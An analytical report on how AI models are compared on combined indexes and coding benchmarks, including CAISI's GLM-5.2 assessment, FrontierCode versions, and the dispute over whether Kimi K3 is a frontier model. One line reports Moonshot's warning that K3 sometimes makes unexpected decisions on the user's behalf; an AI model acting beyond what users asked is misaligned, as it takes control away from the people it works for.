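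The forward gap can be measured for older models, but for today's leaders it has to be forecast, with considerable uncertainty. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-5 was GLM-5.1 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line to estimate when it would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026. The central estimate was March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a 90% range from just under nine months to just over 14.

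Even measuring the backward-looking gap requires some judgment, because companies release models at intervals and a follower's score rarely matches a leader's old score exactly. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has an ECI of 152.7. That score falls between those of GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The lag is seven months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored just above GLM-5.2, and a little over eight if counted from GPT-5 Pro, which scored just below. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, which apply the same method to both sides but can hide a sudden catch-up.

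The measured lag between companies also depends on which dates are used. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Lags based on public releases can understate a company's lead if it holds its best models back for longer than its rivals do.

The choice of index can affect a model's placement more than any of this. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI.

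Both figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are comfortably within the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month window, so the model could well meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model even though, in CAISI's terms, it trails the US frontier. The two organisations can label the model differently while agreeing on the facts.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. Its cybersecurity capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of only about four months. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

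Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. This would have made it a plausible frontier model under the single-domain test, or at least a near miss. CAISI's results don't support the claim:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
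| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6 on SWE-Bench Verified. On PortBench, it also scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which is older than either of the two models Z.ai named.

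Contamination could explain part of the contrast. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so its problems or their solutions may be in training data, and a developer can also train towards that style of task. PortBench doesn't have this problem, because CAISI has never published it. But that also means Z.ai and everyone else have to trust CAISI that the tasks are fair and representative, which matters more when a US government body is grading Chinese models.

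There are still some reasons to trust the overall finding. GLM-5.2 also trailed on the public software benchmark, though by less. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly, and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the maths scores by 5 to 10%. The ECI also places GLM-5.2 slightly further behind than CAISI does.

CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores, a choice that favoured those models. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the public versions have the safeguards on, so customers might get less capability than CAISI measured.

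The maths results show a different weakness. All four models score at least 95% on a set of advanced high-school problems, so the benchmark is too easy to separate them. A seller could truthfully say that GLM-5.2 matches the frontier on this test, but the ranking might be very different on much harder maths.

### Current standings

The leader on the Artificial Analysis index changed several times in the autumn of 2026. Fable 5.1 and Astra shared the lead in September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 of the index in late October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place on 17 November.

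In Epoch AI's August data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. In November, Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 and that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Long leads have become rare. GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

CAISI shows its aggregate score as a chart in reports on particular models. In the July report, Mythos Preview scored highest on five of the nine benchmarks in the main results table, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on the other four. The models that lead the other two indexes had not yet come out.

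### What one number hides

Models with the same combined score can differ in both strengths and cost. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 in September, but Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific coding test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench. Astra also cost less than half as much per task, at $3.26 against $7.63.

The differences are larger for models further down. A single position on a scale doesn't describe Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, well. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it beat GPT-5 on one maths benchmark, by 93.1 to 91.8, and was within a point of it on a broad knowledge test, but it scored 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges.

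A model's rank also varies by profession. In early November, Artificial Analysis compared 15 models on six indexes for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second in economics but seventh in medicine and healthcare. It was only 3 points behind the second-place model in medicine, so many of these places are close to ties. Grok 4.7 was clearly weaker in engineering, where it scored 42, than in strategy and operations, where it scored 55.

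Refusals can also distort a total. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some test questions, including 9% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead, and the pair ranked first. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The pair's score is closer to what a customer gets if the same fallback is available, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

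Combined scores also carry statistical uncertainty, which headlines tend to omit. Epoch AI's range for GLM-5.2 is 149.0 to 159.7, and its range for Claude Fable 5 is 158.2 to 169.2. These ranges overlap slightly even though the central estimates are more than 8 points apart, so it would be a mistake to treat a lead of 1 or 2 points on this index as meaningful.

### Why evaluators still use a single score

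One practical reason to combine scores is that individual benchmarks stop measuring progress once models master them. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the leading models had nearly mastered it. A chart of scores on that benchmark would now be flat even if the models had kept improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that a combined index can track trends over longer periods and compare models that never took the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, adds that such an index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. A fixed set of tests with hand-picked weights is worse at tracking these trends, because each revision makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

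A combined score is harder to interpret, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes this point when comparing the ECI with METR's time horizon. Someone who has never seen the index can make sense of a time horizon of eight hours, but not of an ECI of 155. However, the time horizon comes mainly from software tasks, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a model that leads in coding is also strong elsewhere.

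A combined score also makes it harder to choose flattering evidence. A company announcing a new model can pick the benchmarks on which the model does best, but an outside index applies the same tests to every model. The indexes also tend to agree roughly. scaling01 found the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI highly correlated, and when *Frontier Lag* replaced one with the other, the direction of its first two results stayed the same. Artificial Analysis had scores for only 55% of the papers in that study, so the choice of index also affected how much evidence the researchers could use.

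A total score with a breakdown next to it is probably the most informative format for judging whether a coding leader is a frontier model. Raschka uses this format in *AA Intelligence Index*, in a gallery of AI models where each card shows the official total and a four-part profile covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. A card like this would show Model B's coding score next to the weaker results that lower its total, and readers could apply whichever test they prefer.

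## Coding benchmarks and the models built to lead them

Under the single-domain test, a model that leads or ties in coding is a frontier model, so which models qualify depends heavily on how people measure coding. In September 2026, the software company Cognition's coding model, SWE-2, came within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, according to the company's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). On the next version of FrontierCode, SWE-2 scored 23.8%, below the 27.7% of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026).

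### Tests that run the code

The simplest way to grade code is to run it. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or request, along with the project's code from before a human developer resolved the issue, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. To get credit, the model's fix must pass all the tests that failed on the old code and all those that already passed.

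SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers screened and OpenAI published in 2024. Scores on it became standard in model announcements, but OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

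OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three other models about the problems, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem statements from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word.

These flaws matter most when comparing high scores. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems are defective, so a model that solved every other problem and none of those would score about 84%. CAISI measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview. That model may have guessed what the defective tests required, or it may have seen the answers in training. In either case, a lead of a few points at this level is weak evidence of better coding. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

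Terminal-Bench also relies on tests, but its tasks cover a wider range of work at a command line, and the recent versions are much harder. One task in version 4.0 is to rewrite part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, to run at least 5,000 times faster. The prompt sets out exactly what the new code must do and how the hidden tests will check it. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) praises Terminal-Bench as a test of pure model intelligence, but points out that users rarely write such complete instructions. They expect a coding agent to work out much of what they want from a short request and the existing code.

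### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide whether to merge proposed changes into the main version, may reject code that passes every test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

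The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusts for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. On this scale, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than test scores on average.

Some of the rejected code was just untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem. The ranking of the models can also change, because GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now old.

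FrontierCode is a benchmark designed to include this kind of review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The essential items on its checklist, called blockers, are requirements that a maintainer would insist on before merging a change, and the rest are lesser points such as readability. A solution that meets every blocker but misses lesser points worth 20% of the total weight scores 80%.

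The grading software runs ordinary tests, checks that the model hasn't changed more of the project than it needed to, and uses an AI model to judge style. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, since a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the fault.

In one FrontierCode task, the model has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program printed exactly the same text, but the solution failed because the warning would split in two if someone later changed where the function sends its output. Maintainers have good reason to care about this, but they could reasonably have made it a lesser point instead of a blocker, which shows how much a FrontierCode score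 depends on the standards of particular maintainers.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. This is Cognition's own analysis, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because the company keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Cognition also ranks its own models on the benchmark, which is a clear conflict of interest.

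### Arena's votes and its "Frontier" label

Arena ranks models by what users prefer. A user asks for something, such as a website, and votes for one of two results without knowing which models produced them. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into ratings. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve as item response theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. If Arena's ratings follow the usual chess scale, a model rated 16 points above another should win about 52% of their contests.

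Votes capture things that automated tests miss, such as whether a page looks good and does what the user wanted. But most voters probably don't read the code, so a badly organised program can win if the page works.

Arena instead ranks coding agents by signals from real working sessions. Its Coding Index combines task completion, praise and complaints from users, response to correction, and reliability at the command line. Choosing these signals takes judgment, and some early ones worked badly. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the score for response to correction at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed that rule on 30 September 2026. On 12 October it also changed how it counts command-line errors, and many models' positions on that signal shifted.

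Arena gives a "Frontier" label to the top model in each ranking. In late November, three rankings had three different winners:

| Ranking | "Frontier" model | Lead over second place |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Index, for agents | Claude Fable 5.2 | 107 points |
| Web development | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 points |
| Text chat | Gemini 4 Carbon | 7 points |

This is a very strict form of the single-domain test, since only one model per ranking can pass. GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but has the label in none of the three rankings. Gemini 4 Carbon has the label in Arena's chat ranking because of a 7-point lead, which would give it about 51% of the votes against the runner-up.

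The same pages also call a model "on the frontier" if no cheaper model scores as high, which is the Pareto idea discussed under definitions. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), this group includes GPT-6 Luna at low effort, which scores 453 points below Fable 5.2 but costs about one cent for the median task, compared with $33 for Fable 5.2. A seller could truthfully say that Arena places GPT-6 Luna on the coding frontier.

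### How harness and effort move scores

A coding score depends on the harness and settings as well as the model. Cursor's report on Composer 2 shows how much the harness can matter by listing some rivals' results both in Cursor's harness and as their makers reported them. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 64.8 on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness and 77.3 in OpenAI's figures. Part of the difference comes from three tasks that OpenAI's safety filters blocked, which Cursor counted as failures. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness and 73.0 in Moonshot's figures.

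Differences between two scores for the same model can decide which model is ahead. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 on the official leaderboard, using Claude Code, and 65.4 in an optimised run that Anthropic published. Composer 2 therefore leads or trails Opus 4.6 by 3.7 points, depending on which Opus 4.6 score is used.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks and works before it finishes, has a similar effect. On Arena's Coding Index, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1,329 at maximum effort, above Claude Opus 5.5's 1,315 at high effort. Opus 5.5 scores 1,380 at maximum effort, but the cost of a typical task rises from $4.71 to $8.60. Some models benefit much more than others. *What FrontierCode actually tells*, a commentary on Cognition's results, notes that Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum, while GPT-5.5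 stayed at 5 to 6% at every setting.

One response is to hold the harness and effort level constant. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that runs every model at maximum effort in the same minimal harness, for up to 20 hours per task. This isolates the model, but it may be unfair to a model trained to use particular tools. For FrontierCode, Epoch AI explains, Cognition instead runs models in various harnesses and reports each at its best effort level. Arena likewise treats an agent as a model together with its harness. That is closer to what customers buy, and I expect most of them to care about it more, but a high score doesn't show whether the model or the harness is responsible for the result.

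### How a near-tie on FrontierCode became a wide gap

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than before and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a closely related piece of code, for example, the model should fix both. Cognition published both versions' scores for eight models:

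| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

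SWE-2 placed third on version 1.1, 3.3 points behind Astra and 4.6 behind Opus 5.5. On version 2.0 it placed sixth, 18.9 points behind Astra and 21.6 behind Opus 5.5. Anyone who had called SWE-2 a frontier coding model because of the near-tie on version 1.1 would have had to withdraw the label seven weeks after its release, although the model hadn't changed.

Cognition made SWE-2 from Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, which had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition added more, with a reward for each attempt of

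R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is its cost, and λ is a penalty that depends on the effort level. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar at low effort and 0.01 at maximum effort. A success that costs $6 then earns 0.4 at low effort but 0.94 at maximum, so the model learns to be frugal in one setting and persistent in the other.

SWE-2's drop on the new tasks doesn't really suggest that Cognition had trained it towards the company's own benchmark. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the harder tasks. Kimi K3 lost slightly more points than SWE-2, and general models such as Gemini 4 Argon also lost more than 20. More likely, version 1.1 was poor at separating these models. It put all eight within 11 points of each other, whereas version 2.0 spread them over 28.

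Evidence of the gap already existed when SWE-2 came out. Cognition reported that the model scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of both Fable 5.1 and Astra, but only 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Astra 57.9%. Both results were in the same table, but the announcement's opening paragraph mentioned only the near-tie on FrontierCode.

The gap then narrowed quickly. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026) reports that a new model made from the same base scored 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 47.3% for Opus 5.5. Cognition attributes much of the improvement to "targeting general intelligence and long-horizon workflows", and it trained the model on tasks from science and cybersecurity as well as ordinary programming. If Cognition is right about the cause, this broader training made the model better at coding.

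SWE-2.1 is further behind on some other coding tests. It scored 54.9 on SWE Marathon, where Opus 5.5 scored 73.1, and 44.0 on ProgramBench, where GPT-6.2 Sol scored 66.0. Kimi K3.1, a later Moonshot model, scored only 19.9 on FrontierCode 2.0 but beat SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 by 59.7 to 50.0, so the ranking of models varies even among hard coding benchmarks.

The effect of specialist training also depends on the base model. For SWE-2 Flash, Cognition used a much smaller base, Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines, and raised its FrontierCode 2.0 score from 3.2% to 24.0%, level with SWE-2, which is ten times the size. But SWE-2 Flash scored 13 points lower than SWE-2 on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, so the two aren't equally good at coding.

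### How Cursor made Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor has described its training in more detail than most companies. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model with about a trillion parameters. To check whether further training on code would improve results in the later reinforcement learning stage, Cursor ran a smaller experiment with an Alibaba model. It gave three copies different amounts of this training, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

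In the reinforcement learning stage, Cursor rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice. It also penalised effort, using the formula

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines things like the amount of text the model generates and the number of tools it uses, and k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points and the next 5 units cost another 2. Each extra step therefore matters less as a task gets longer, which encourages the model to be quick on easy tasks without giving up on hard ones.

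Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in a close copy of its product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and added written hints. When the model used a tool wrongly, the training software inserted a hint and taught the model from the corrected version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in The Batch newsletter.

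The measured benefit was largest on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, where Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for its base model, Kimi K2.5. That put it between Opus 4.6 (58.2) and GPT-5.4 (63.9). On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5. CursorBench may well be the more realistic of the two, because its tasks come from Cursor engineers' work and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks. But it is also the test most similar to Composer's training, and outsiders can't inspect it.

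Cursor's *Composer* page claims "frontier-level coding" for Composer 2.5. Besides Cursor's own figures, there are results from Artificial Analysis and from Cognition, a competitor, whose scores appear in a table by Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*:

| Benchmark | Source of Composer's score | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at best effort | Cursor | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
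| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at default effort | Cursor | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Cursor | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 63 | 67 | 65 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 25.6 | 38.5 | 43.0 |

The claim holds up fairly well on the first three benchmarks and on the Artificial Analysis index, where Composer 2.5 came third. Composer 2.5 also beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on that index when they ran in Cursor's harness, so customers who plan to use Cursor anyway have good reason to choose it. The claim doesn't hold on FrontierCode, where Composer 2.5 was 13 to 17 points behind. Cognition's setup may have put Composer at some disadvantage, since the same table gives it only 71.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 8 points below Cursor's figure. Still, the pattern fits METR's finding that code that passes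 tests isn't necessarily code a maintainer would accept.

### Whether Cursor could build a frontier model

Moonshot employees worked out that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it had been a mistake not to mention this at launch. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) argues that Cursor can't afford to build its own frontier model because it can't match the billions that Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their base models.

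Cursor replied that most of the work was its own. Its employee Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the total compute went into its own further training and reinforcement learning.

If the base accounts for 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, Cursor used more than five times as much as Moonshot had used on the base, so it could presumably have paid for the computing needed to train a model like Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 was well behind the leaders, so this doesn't show that Cursor could have built a rival to Opus 4.6. Compute used for coding practice also doesn't supply the broad knowledge that the overall test requires.

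Cursor didn't claim that breadth. "It won't help you do your taxes," Sanger told Bloomberg, adding that Composer 2 wouldn't be able to write poems either. This is probably an exaggeration, since the model started as a general-purpose one. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* argues that Cursor needs a model that solves developers' problems quickly and cheaply, not a generalist. The Decoder also sees a challenge to the larger companies, because if a small team can get similar coding results by adapting an open-weight model, an expensive proprietary base is worth less than it seemed, at least for coding.

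Cursor is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, using ten times as much total compute. The result may show whether Cursor can do without another developer's base model. It would be hard to credit that result to Cursor alone, though, because Cursor's page now carries the notice "Cursor is now Grok Build".

### Grok, Muse Wonder and Ergo

Some general-purpose models also come close to the leaders on certain coding or agent tests. Grok 4.6, which Arena added to its rankings in August 2026, scored 48.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than 3 points behind Fable 5.1, and was slightly ahead of it on DeepSWE. But on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 20.3%, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

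Grok 4.7 held up better than SWE-2 on FrontierCode 2.0, placing third of eight models, but it scored 14 points below Astra. Its other coding results are very uneven. In Cognition's November table, it scored 73.4 on SWE-Atlas QA, a set of questions about code, only 4 points below Opus 5.5. On SWE Marathon, it scored 7.9, while Opus 5.5 scored 73.1. No Grok model was in the top 15 of Arena's Coding Index or its web-development ranking in late November. On these results, Grok 4.7 is a capable general model that comes close to the leaders on some coding tests, but calling it "frontier in coding" would be too generous.

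Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks when it introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026. Artificial Analysis gave the model 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, so it fails the overall test. It doesn't lead the independent coding results either. Arena ranked Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version, 18th on its Coding Index, although 10th on task completion alone, and 14th in web development. The standard version did best in everyday chat, where it was fourth, 15 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the single-domain test, the case for Muse Wonder is therefore stronger in chat than in coding.

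Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) emphasizes its speed and low cost. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the Chinese models Ergo is meant to replace, beat it on two coding tests. Ergo may be good value for a company that wants to run an American model on its own machines, but it is not a coding leader, since it trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points on the test Amazon chose.

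## The disagreement over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within days, some people were citing it as proof that America had lost its lead in AI, while others said K3 was about six months behind. K3 is a general-purpose model, but its most striking result was in coding, so it set off the most public dispute so far over whether to use the overall test or the single-domain test. Most of the people involved disagreed less about how good K3 was than about whether to call it frontier.

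### What Moonshot claimed

Moonshot AI claimed "frontier-level performance" for K3 but conceded from the start that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Moonshot could have claimed a narrow win over Sol on this basis, but it listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" with both leaders among K3's limitations. It also warned that the model sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

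scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot picked cover vision or agentic work, and that the list includes no serious maths and nothing on cybersecurity. Those turned out to be two of K3's weakest areas.

Even in coding, K3 beat Fable 5 on only three of eight benchmarks, and none of the three wins is very secure. The margin on ProgramBench was one point. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it was 3.7 points in the announcement, but a later model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, from Moonshot AI, raises Fable 5's score and leaves a margin of 0.3. On SWE Marathon, K3 scored 42 to Fable 5's 35, but the card discloses that Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks. (It isn't clear how much this hurt, since the fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored 40 by itself.)

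Moonshot's own harness doesn't seem to have raised K3's scores much. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in that harness and 67.3 in the benchmark's standard one. On Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, it did slightly better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in Moonshot's software.

Some press coverage made Moonshot's claims sound broader than they were. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Moonshot, K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Sol, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In its announcement, Moonshot used those words only for the results of one test, in which the models had up to 24 hours to speed up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Fortune's sentence implies that Moonshot claimed to beat Sol in general, when it had said the opposite.

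### The results by domain

K3's best-known result was first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which is based on user votes. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. According to The Deep View's *The catch behind Kimi K3's benchmark leap*, K3 led six of the seven categories, including marketing pages and data displays, and came second to Fable 5 in games. On the Elo scale used in chess, its 48-point overall lead means that voters would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

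The table compares K3 with the two leaders on selected tests. The first and last rows come from Arena and Artificial Analysis, and the rest come from Moonshot's tables, which draw partly on outside leaderboards.

| Domain | Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding | Arena rating | 1,679 | 1,631 | 1,618 |
| Software engineering | DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
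| Long coding projects | FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Business projects | AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 |
| Physics research | CritPt | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Hard questions, many subjects | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Combined | Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 | 59 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third and judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 was especially good at office work. It came first on AutomationBench-AA with 53%. On AA-Briefcase it met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). The AA-Briefcase files are private, so K3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

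These results make K3 a poor match for the hypothetical Model B, which ties for the lead in coding and is mediocre at everything else. K3 led in one branch of coding, was close to the leaders in office work and was weak in some other areas. It was also slow, taking nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase, and it cost more to run there than Opus 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, K3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

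K3's weakest result was in maths. It solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. scaling01 notes that this score put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The maths results probably help explain why K3 did worse on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 first predicted an ECI of 158.3 by converting K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI then released some early benchmark results, and scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's figures to calculate an unofficial, preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2.

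### Who concluded what

Axios made the boldest claim, that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It cited K3's first place in front-end coding, its position above Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and its price. But its next sentence says only that K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago", which would leave America with a lead of a few weeks. The day before, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 performs in real work.

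The argument from price was also weaker than it looked. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, but Willison called it the most expensive model a Chinese lab had released in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, only slightly less than Sol at $1.04.

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, called K3 "frontier class" because it scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, a cutoff the firm described as unofficial. GLM-5.2 also passed the cutoff, with a score of 51, although CAISI had put it about six months behind the leaders.

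The researcher Nathan Lambert called K3 "a true frontier model" in *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He based this on its high places in several rankings, including second on an index by the testing company Vals AI. He estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models, or between open and closed ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. He ranked Moonshot third among companies by the strength of their best models, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

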